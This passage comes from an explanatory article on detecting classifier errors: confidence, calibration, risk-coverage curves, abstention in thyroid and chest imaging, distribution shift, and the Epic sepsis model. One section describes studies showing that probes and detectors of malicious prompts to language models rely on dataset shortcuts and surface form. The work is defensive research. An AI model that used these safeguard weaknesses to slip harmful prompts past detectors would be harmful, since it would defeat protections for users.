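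Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, found this kind of local overconfidence in a real classifier. They trained it to distinguish cats from dogs, left black cats out of the training photographs and then applied temperature scaling. The classifier was well calibrated overall on the test images it called cats. Their search altered each image until the classifier changed its answer, and selected images that needed unusually little alteration given the classifier's confidence. Among the first 20 images selected, errors were four times as common as that confidence implied. The bandit search and Bansal and Weld's search found errors at about the expected rate. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on a light background.

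Temperature scaling can also stop working when the data change. In another of their tests, the researchers set a face classifier's temperature using colour photographs. The classifier was 98% accurate on colour photographs but only 81% accurate on black-and-white ones. Even the older searches then found nearly twice as many errors as expected. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks (2021)* cites earlier evidence that accuracy and calibration both get worse when new data differ from the training data.

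### Are confident errors the most dangerous?

Many researchers treat confident errors as the most dangerous kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. People check answers that come with low confidence and act on the others without checking.
2. Nothing else reveals the unchecked errors before they do harm.
3. An error does more harm if nobody corrects it.
4. Confident errors are not otherwise less harmful than errors with low confidence.

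It follows that a confident error does more harm on average.

Many systems ask people to review only the predictions the model is unsure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes image labelling in which a person verifies a photograph only if the model is uncertain. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A3Rank* that a system which rejects answers below a confidence of, say, 0.7 has no protection against wrong answers above it. Raising the cut-off catches more of these errors but gives people more cases to review, a trade-off that evaluators plot as a risk-coverage curve. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical student who spends little time on course videos because he is struggling. Most past students who spent little time on the videos already knew the material, so the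 model confidently predicts that he will pass. His teachers have little time, so they don't step in, and he fails.

Confident errors vary more in whether anything else reveals them. Attenberg and colleagues contrast hate speech, where a company may never learn that it missed a page, with card fraud, where the customer eventually complains. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) shows that simple automatic checks can catch some confident errors. If software detects a car in one frame of a video, loses it in the next and finds it again in the one after, at least one answer is probably wrong, however confident the software was. In the paper's tests, 88% to 100% of the cases that such checks flagged were real errors. But these checks depend on inconsistency, so they flag nothing if the filter calls every version of a dialect threat benign.

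Attenberg and colleagues measure an error's severity by how far the score was from the truth, not by how much damage the error did, so they describe errors at 100% confidence as highly severe. But a death threat that a filter misses with 60% confidence can do more harm than an insult it misses with 99% confidence. Higher confidence therefore indicates greater harm only on average, and only if serious cases aren't concentrated among the doubtful ones.

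For the fictional filter, the argument holds if moderators read only the 650 doubtful messages. If they recognise 90% of the harmful messages they read, they catch 36 of the 40 misses in that group. The other 4 reach their targets, along with the 60 misses that are confident errors.

Now suppose moderators read every message before delivery, without seeing the filter's confidence, and still recognise 90% of the harmful ones. Four of the 40 doubtful misses and six of the 60 confident ones get through. Each miss has the same 10% chance of doing harm, so a confident error is no more dangerous than any other. The argument fails here because its premise about checking is false. It also fails if there are no moderators, since every miss then gets through.

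Confident errors can still be more dangerous under full review if moderators see the filter's confidence and defer to it. If they catch 90% of 40 doubtful misses but only half of 60 confident ones, 4 doubtful and 30 confident misses get through. An operator can reduce this risk by hiding the filter's answer until the moderator has decided.

Few operators can afford to have someone read every message. A cheaper option is to review the 650 doubtful messages and the 300 dialect messages that the filter confidently called benign. These 950 messages are 11% of those the filter let through, but they contain 85 of its 100 misses. The other 15 are spread over 7,700 messages, so a moderator would have to read more than 500 messages, on average, to find each one.

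## Using confidence scores to catch failures

An operator who sends the 650 doubtful messages to moderators uses the filter only for messages it classifies with high confidence. Computer scientists call this selective classification. It works only as well as the underlying failure detection, which ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Turning wrong answers into missing ones

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish content failures, in which a component delivers a wrong output, from omission failures, in which it delivers nothing. Omission failures are usually easier to handle, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one, while the rest of the system can detect a missing answer and turn to a fallback, such as a human moderator.

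Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, apply this distinction to classifiers. They describe a safety wrapper, a program that checks each answer and blocks any that seem wrong. Their wrapper uses nine measures of uncertainty, including the classifier's highest probability, whether other classifiers agree, and whether the classifier gives similar cases the same answer.

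A wrapper divides a classifier's answers into four groups. Here are the groups for the 8,650 messages that the fictional filter let through, if the operator withholds every answer with confidence below 95%:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 7,940 | 60 | 8,000 |
| Withheld | 610 | 40 | 650 |
| Total | 8,550 | 100 | 8,650 |

The wrapper misses more than half of the 100 errors, and it withholds about 15 right answers for every error it catches. It also can't add any right answers, because it can only block answers.

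Zoppi and colleagues report that their wrapper caught every error in some tests. That result means little without the number of correct answers it withheld, because a wrapper that withholds everything also catches every error. Withholding can also do harm, since a withheld message asking for urgent help may arrive too late if no moderator is on duty.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of answers that the system delivers, and selective risk is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. In the table, coverage is 8,000 of 8,650, or 92.5%, and selective risk is 60 of 8,000, or 0.75%. If the system withheld no answers, coverage would be 100% and selective risk would be 1.16%.

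Each confidence cut-off gives one pair of figures, and a risk-coverage curve plots them all. To summarise the curve in one number, evaluators use the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. For n answers ranked from most to least confident:

AURC = (1/n) × Σₖ (errors among the first k answers / k)

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, and two are wrong. The system first delivers only the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on.

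| Answers delivered | Confidence of the latest | Latest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.75 | right | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.65 | wrong | 2 | 0.222 |
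| 10 | 0.60 | right | 2 | 0.200 |

The last column sums to 1.640, so the AURC is 0.164. A random ranking would score 0.2 on average, because the delivered answers would have the overall error rate at every level of coverage. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and score 0.031. This classifier's ranking is only slightly better than chance.

Most of the AURC comes from the error at 0.97, because it stays among the delivered answers at almost every cut-off. If that error and the right answer at 0.75 swapped confidence scores, the AURC would fall to 0.055.

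Nearly half of the total comes from the first five rows, where the system withholds at least half of its answers. An operator who can't withhold that many should look at the selective risk at realistic coverage levels instead of the average.

### Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking

Suppose two classifiers each give 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. The first assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. The second assigns 0.98 to 500 answers, of which 490 are right, and 0.62 to the other 500, of which 310 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If moderators can review 500 answers, the first classifier's scores don't help them choose which ones, and about 100 errors remain among the other 500. With the second, they can review the 500 less confident answers, which leaves 10 errors in the rest.

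Confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated but still useful for catching errors. A third classifier gives the same answers as the second, but its confidence is 0.999 where the second's is 0.98, and 0.96 where the second's is 0.62. Its expected calibration error is about 18 percentage points. But its scores rank the answers in the same order, so reviewing the less confident half still leaves 10 errors.

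Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, point out that calibration methods rescale scores without changing their order, so they can't repair a bad ranking. In one of their examples, a classifier of clothing pictures was more confident in a wrong answer, at 0.94, than in a right one. Its training data contained hardly any pictures like the one it got wrong. (With three or more categories, temperature scaling can change the order of some answers, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.)

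Whether an operator needs good calibration as well as a good ranking depends on how they choose the cut-off. An operator whose moderators can read 500 messages a day needs only a good ranking. An operator who sets the cut-off by cost also needs good calibration, as with the threshold for flagging messages. If the aim is to withhold any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, the third classifier's answers at 0.96 would skip review, although 38% of them are wrong.

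### One test for four research fields

By the early 2020s, four groups of researchers were trying to detect classifiers' failures, each with its own tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, brought their methods together in one comparison:

- Misclassification detection measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.
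- Selective classification studies the trade-off between risk and coverage.
- Predictive uncertainty quantification judges probabilities by measures that mix ranking with calibration.
- Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data.

Tests in the last field didn't match the field's stated purpose. A method scored higher for flagging an unusual image even if the classifier labeled it correctly, and for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier mislabeled it.

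Jaeger and colleagues compared the methods by AURC on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, medical images and house numbers. They tested on ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, and entirely new categories. For a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears, an unfamiliar kind of ape is a new subtype and a meerkat is a new category.

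The baseline was the highest softmax probability. Softmax is the last step in most neural classifiers and turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Either this baseline or a version that averages 50 slightly different runs of the network was best or close to best in every test except those with new categories. On ordinary wildlife photographs, the baseline's AURC was 0.062, while three specialised methods scored between 0.096 and 0.143. On medical images with a shift, however, one of the three did better than the baseline, scoring 0.132 against 0.143.

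Methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs did best when the new categories had nothing to do with the task, but often did badly otherwise. One of them measures how far an image is from the training data. When a classifier of everyday objects received pictures from unrelated categories, this method scored 0.185 and the softmax baseline scored 0.208 (lower is better). On wildlife photographs with a milder shift, the method scored 0.170 and the baseline scored 0.071.

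AURC also resolved a conflict between earlier measures. On two collections of small photographs, a method called ConfidNet ranked errors better than the averaged baseline, but averaging made the classifier itself more accurate. AURC accounts for both effects, and it showed that the averaged baseline left fewer errors undetected.

To find out why an answer is doubtful as well as how doubtful it is, Lahoti and colleagues train a second model to predict a classifier's errors and to separate three sources of uncertainty: cases that are hard to tell apart, gaps in the training data, and a model too simple for the task. The respective remedies would be to abstain, collect more data, and build a better model. Jaeger and colleagues didn't test this method, but their results are a reason for caution. They found that a measure meant to detect gaps in the model's knowledge did no better on shifted data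 than one meant to detect ambiguous cases, although it should have.

Many systems accidentally weaken the softmax baseline by storing probabilities at 32-bit precision. This rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. The rounding affected about 82% of one accurate classifier's answers, and switching to 64-bit precision cut the AURC by almost three-quarters. Operators should check for this problem before adopting a more elaborate detector.

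### What softmax confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim give a geometric reason why softmax confidence fails to reveal some errors. One of the classifiers they study describes each image with 768 numbers, called features, just before its last step. Softmax confidence reduces these to one number. For any given image, small changes to the features affect the confidence most in one direction and have almost no effect in the 767 directions at right angles to it. An image can therefore become less typical of its predicted category while the confidence stays about the same.

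This doesn't prove that the ignored directions contain anything useful, so Shin and Kim tested many ways of measuring them. Their resulting method, Canary, needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Take the training images that the classifier got right, and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most.
2. Remove those directions from every image's features, leaving a remainder. The main directions mostly separate the categories, which softmax confidence already reflects.
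3. For a new image, measure the distance from its remainder to the 100th nearest remainder among training images of the predicted category. A large distance means that the image is atypical.
4. Compare the image's confidence and distance with those of validation images that the classifier got right. Let s₁ be the share of those images with no higher confidence and s₂ the share that are further from their category.
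5. Combine the two, with a weight w chosen on validation images:

score = w × ln s₁ + (1 − w) × ln s₂

For the five main classifiers, w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so softmax confidence kept most of the influence. For three of the five, the table shows how many percentage points Canary added to the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Test images | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
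|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard (ImageNet-A) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Artistic and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Separately collected photographs (ObjectNet) | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures, two other classifiers gained an average of 0.4 and 0.1 points. Canary helped most where softmax confidence was worst at ranking errors. Shin and Kim confirmed this with two versions of the same network that differed only in the final stage of training. The version with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08. An operator can therefore estimate the benefit in advance from ordinary validation images.

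These improvements are modest. On the hard photographs, EfficientNet-B4's figure rose only from 62.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. The method's main advantage is that it almost never makes the ranking worse. It matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 test conditions on excess AURC (AURC minus the best score possible at the classifier's accuracy), and the three losses were tiny. But 375 of those conditions were artificial corruptions, so the result is weaker evidence about natural changes than the total suggests.

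Canary also can't catch an error on an image that looks typical of the wrong category. The same limit would apply if someone adapted it to the fictional filter. A threat in the dialect might stand out if the training data contained few benign messages in that dialect, but not if the threat closely resembled the benign messages in the data.

### A classifier that leaves unclear scans to a radiologist

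*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that suggests whether a thyroid lump needs a biopsy. It has five neural networks with the same design and training images but different random starting points. The system abstains in two situations.

First, it sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much. The measure of disagreement is mutual information:

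MI = H(average probability) − average of H(each network's probability)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5. If all five networks give a 0.5 probability of cancer, the two terms are equal and MI is zero, because the networks' outputs agree even though each is as uncertain as possible. The system therefore also sends an image to a radiologist if the average probability is neither low nor high enough for a suggestion.

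The researchers tested the system on 5,000 images, of which 3,574 showed cancer. It recommended a biopsy for 60% of images, suggested no biopsy for 9% and left 31% to a radiologist. The system suggested no biopsy for only 14 of the cancers, but it made that suggestion for about 443 images in total, so about 3% of its no-biopsy suggestions were wrong. The researchers had set the cut-offs on other images, aiming to keep this error rate at or below 2%.

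Simpler uncertainty measures, including one based on the highest softmax probability, ranked the errors better than mutual information did. This fits with what Jaeger and colleagues had found on other kinds of images.

The researchers then applied the system to 614 images from another collection without adjusting it. Calibration error rose from 1.4 to 19 percentage points, and the share of images left to a radiologist rose from 31% to 84%. The second increase overstates the effect of the new images, because the researchers appear to have used a stricter limit on disagreement in this test, which would have sent about half of the original images to review. Abstaining so often is safer than guessing, but it saves little work, and the poor calibration makes the remaining suggestions less trustworthy too.

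Abstention is more complicated when one image can show several conditions. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, use the entropy of each answer to decide whether a classifier should abstain on each of four findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Their system rejects a film only if it abstains on all four. The display therefore has to show which answers are missing from an accepted film, or a doctor may read them as negative.

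Rare findings are also difficult. Only 1.6% of the films showed edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. A classifier that gives nearly every film an edema score close to zero has low entropy on all of them, so a missed case looks as certain as a film without edema. Aperstein and colleagues allow a separate cut-off for each finding, which can help if the missed cases score a little higher than the films without edema.

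### Who bears the burden of abstention

Someone has to review the cases a classifier leaves undecided. The fictional moderators read about 16 doubtful messages for each harmful one they find. The thyroid study's 31% review rate would probably be higher in an ordinary clinic. The published counts imply that the system sent about 60% of the benign images to review but only 20% of the malignant ones, and 71% of the test images were malignant. If 10% were malignant and these rates stayed the same, the system would send about 56% of images to a radiologist.

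The objection is weaker where specialists would have examined every case anyway. Abstention can then reduce their workload or help them decide when to ignore the software. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study in which software for reading mammograms flagged unreliable predictions so that radiologists would rely on their own judgment. Radiologists using it detected 93% or 95% of cancers (the article gives both figures), compared with 73% using ordinary AI software and 62% without AI. Specificity didn't differ significantly. The reported figures suggest that roughly half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in real screening. One of the researchers, Manisha Bahl, called for larger studies in more diverse populations.

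Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the fictional filter wrongly flags 5% of benign messages in the dialect, as it does elsewhere. The messages it lets through then divide as follows:

| | Let through | Withheld as doubtful | Harmful share without withholding | Harmful share of those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 345 | 45 (13%) | 17.4% | 15.0% |
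| All others | 8,305 | 605 (7%) | 0.48% | 0.19% |

The operator withholds dialect messages almost twice as often as others, but this cuts the harmful share by only 14% in the dialect, compared with about 60% for other messages, because the filter is confident about most of the dialect threats it misses. An evaluator has to calculate coverage and selective risk for each slice to find these differences, since they are not visible in the overall fall in selective risk from 1.16% to 0.75%.

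Sending all 345 dialect messages to moderators would protect recipients better, but it would also delay the 285 harmless ones. Outside the dialect, only 7% of the harmless messages that the filter lets through are delayed. People who write in the dialect could reasonably object to this difference, even if they are also most exposed to the threats.

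## Performance that depends on the dataset

All the figures for the fictional filter come from one test set. An operator who expects the same figures next year, or on another platform, relies on three premises:

1. The messages the filter meets later resemble the test messages, both in kind and in proportion.
2. The labels still mean the same thing, so a moderator would give the same message the same label.
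3. The features the filter uses still predict the label.

If any of these is false, a score can be right for the test set and badly wrong elsewhere.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a classifier and the cases it classifies later. In the table, x is a message, y is its label and P is a probability.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
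|---|---|---|
| Inputs | P(x), while P(y given x) stays the same | Users start writing much shorter messages |
| Prevalence | P(y), while P(x given y) stays the same | The share of harmful messages falls from 10% to 1% |
| Subgroup mix | The size of each slice, while the cases within it stay the same | The dialect supplies half of the harmful messages instead of a tenth |
| Label meaning | P(y given x) | The platform starts to count insults as harmful |
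| New classes | The set of possible labels | A filter that sorts messages into threats, insults and harmless ones meets its first scam |

The first three kinds violate the first premise, and the last two violate the second. The third premise fails when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The chest drain in the pneumothorax X-rays was probably a shortcut. Relying on a shortcut doesn't visibly hurt performance until the data shift and the feature no longer predicts the label, for instance when a hospital uses the model mainly on patients who haven't yet been treated.

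Real changes rarely fit one row. A platform with younger users may bring new slang, more threats and different rules all at once. Changes in message length or in the share of messages in the dialect are easier to notice than a change in label meaning, because an operator can measure them without labels.

### A systematic miss that looks like a dataset effect

If the operator moves the filter to a platform where half of the harmful messages are in the dialect, the unchanged filter still misses 60% of those and 4.4% of the others.

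| | Harmful messages, first platform | Misses | Harmful messages, second platform | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 100 | 60 | 500 | 300 |
| All others | 900 | 40 | 500 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 322 (32%) |

If d is the dialect's share of harmful messages, the overall miss rate is:

miss rate = d × 60% + (1 − d) × 4.4%

An evaluator who divided the first test set into slices would report a systematic miss, while one who saw only the two totals would report the same failure as performance that depends on the dataset. The second evaluator might blame the new platform and retrain the filter on a random sample of its messages, even though the filter needs to improve on only one dialect.

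The formula also helps to check whether the mix of messages explains a change in the miss rate. If the operator measures a miss rate of 32% on the second platform, the larger share of dialect messages accounts for the whole increase. If the rate is 45%, something else has changed too. On a platform where nobody writes in the dialect, the miss rate would fall to 4.4%, even though the filter would be no better at recognising threats in the dialect.

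This check works only for slices that someone has recorded. For other differences, evaluators need tests on data from several sources.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Developers usually pool their data, shuffle them and set some aside for testing, so the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, developers train the classifier on all their datasets except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until every dataset has been left out once.

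In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two approaches on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which ask a language model for something harmful or try to make it disobey its instructions. The data consisted of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. Fomin merged two of the datasets for testing because they were so similar, which left 17.

The main classifiers were linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, in this case while the model processes a prompt. A linear probe adds up weighted features of that activity. Fomin trained probes on four language models. The table shows each probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranked malicious prompts above benign ones.

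| Language model | Shuffled data | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama probe, the share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The shuffled test was also no help in choosing between the probes. Both Qwen probes did slightly better than the Llama probe on that test, but much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

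The AUC figures need some care, because each left-out dataset has its own classifier. The second column pools scores from 17 classifiers, so it can fall simply because they use different scales. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't have this problem. On six datasets that came with their own test sets, the Llama probe's accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points lower when its training data excluded the dataset. One of the six consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron, all of them benign. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them after training on other Enron emails, and 17.4% without that training. (The two tests used different samples of the emails.)

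The size of the drop was hard to predict. On one dataset that contained only malicious prompts, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of them without having trained on that dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### Feature retention

Scores on shuffled data are probably high partly because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier can label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

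To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight. The retention of feature j measures how well its weight survives the removal of any one dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ (weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature that responds to email layout has a weight of −2.0, which makes it evidence that a prompt is benign. The weight shrinks to −0.3 when the Enron emails are left out, but stays at −1.8 or stronger when any other single dataset is left out. The feature's retention is therefore 0.3/2.0, or 0.15. A negative retention means that the weight changes sign when one dataset is left out.

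Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have looked trustworthy in a simpler check, because they were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones. The weight of one of the six fell to 3% of its original value when one dataset was missing.

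However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is misleading. If all the dialect messages in the fictional filter's training data came from one platform, even a feature that correctly recognised threats in the dialect would have low retention, because it would lose most of its weight without that platform's data.

Shortcuts of this kind also may not explain the drop in performance. Fomin doesn't claim that they do, because after Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on datasets with both kinds of prompt changed by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently carried the same information.

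Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either, changing accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the parts of Llama's activity that best identified a prompt's dataset caused the largest loss. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, while deleting the same number of random parts had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies a malicious prompt, so developers can't simply remove the first without losing some of the second.

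### Harmless text in a familiar form

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the datasets used to train them. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests. They still recognised 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar set of benign prompts, so most of the errors were harmful requests that the probes missed.

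The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the form of the harmful requests instead of their content. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a question about how to make a bomb became one about how to make bread. The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as benign.

They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions of two of the collections, changing the form but keeping the content. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them as benign, so the probes must have reacted to the form. Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

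Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%. This shows that a classifier could do well on these tests without using the meaning of the text, though it doesn't show that the probes worked the same way. Comparing a complex classifier with a very simple one is a quick way to check whether a test set is too easy.

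These probes were trained on only one harmful and one benign dataset, which makes shortcuts especially likely. Fomin's Llama probe, which was trained on many more datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 43% of HarmBench. More varied training data therefore seems to help without solving the problem.

### The best classifier changes with the test set

The dataset can also change which classifier performs best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors of malicious prompts on the same 694 examples. They tested each detector on new prompts from the training sources and on three outside test sets. The first outside set paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second paired malicious prompts with harmless ones that contain suspicious wording, and the third was a larger standard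 benchmark.

The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over three training runs. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the malicious and benign categories.

| Detector | Training sources | Ordinary instructions | Lookalikes | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.81** | 0.67 |
| Sentence embeddings plus rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | **0.73** |
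| RoBERTa | **0.95** | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.64 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, language models that the researchers trained further for this task, scored far higher than the other detectors on familiar sources. The word-frequency detector scored lowest there but highest on the lookalikes. Akinrele and Gowda attribute that high score to wording in the lookalike test set that happens to separate the two categories well. They don't conclude that word frequencies are a sound basis for detection, and the same detector was the weakest of the four on ordinary instructions.

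The researchers made a small change to the word-frequency detector, adding checks for phrases typical of malicious prompts. Its score on familiar sources rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but its score on the lookalikes, where harmless prompts contain suspicious wording too, fell from 0.81 to 0.62. A developer who tested only on familiar sources would have kept the change.

The ranking also depended on how many false alarms the operator could accept. With false alarms limited to 1% on the lookalikes, DeBERTa caught 35% of the malicious prompts and the word-frequency detector caught 23%, though DeBERTa's figure varied a lot between training runs. With the same limit, DeBERTa caught 74% on familiar sources and only 10% on the standard benchmark. The 74% is rough because the familiar test set had only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms.

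The training set was small, and detectors trained on more data might perform more evenly across datasets. But a commercial-style scanner used without retraining was just as uneven, scoring 0.72 on the standard benchmark and 0.45 on the lookalikes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays.

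Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's sensitivity in the same test as 33%, which means it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

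Part of the discrepancy came from the labels. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health authorities and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. A score based on Epic's definition was still of little use to a hospital that wanted early warnings.

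The model also seems to have relied on a shortcut. Its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays and calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
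|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. The figure may somewhat understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay, and a patient whose record stops after a few hours has had fewer chances to get a high score. Less is also known about patients early in their stay.

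Later research found large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. Patel and colleagues report AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had the two lowest AUCs. The cause is more likely the mix of patients than the sepsis rate itself, since sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill. Prevalence alone can't lower the AUC, which compares one patient with sepsis and one without.

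### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all done this. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, so it seems to depend much less on their suspicions.

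But the threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases varied widely. One health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first used the second's threshold, it would miss many more cases. Precision at these thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

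Some of the variation probably reflects which patients were in each test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the new version on 198,494 encounters in one hospital network. About two-thirds were emergency visits after which the patient went home. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. People with minor complaints are easy to recognise as not having sepsis, so including many of them raises the AUC. This may partly explain why the two health systems with the highest figures in Wong and colleagues' study also had the shortest typical visits. Wong and colleagues point to simpler patients and to sepsis that began before arrival, which is easier to detect than sepsis that develops in hospital.

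Dutta and colleagues also tested the effect of label meaning by applying three established definitions of sepsis to the same model and patients. The definitions identified 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 patients with sepsis, and the AUCs were 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89, respectively. A hospital that compares two published AUCs for this model can therefore see a difference of 0.09 that is due only to the definition of sepsis.

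### Is leaving out a whole dataset too harsh?

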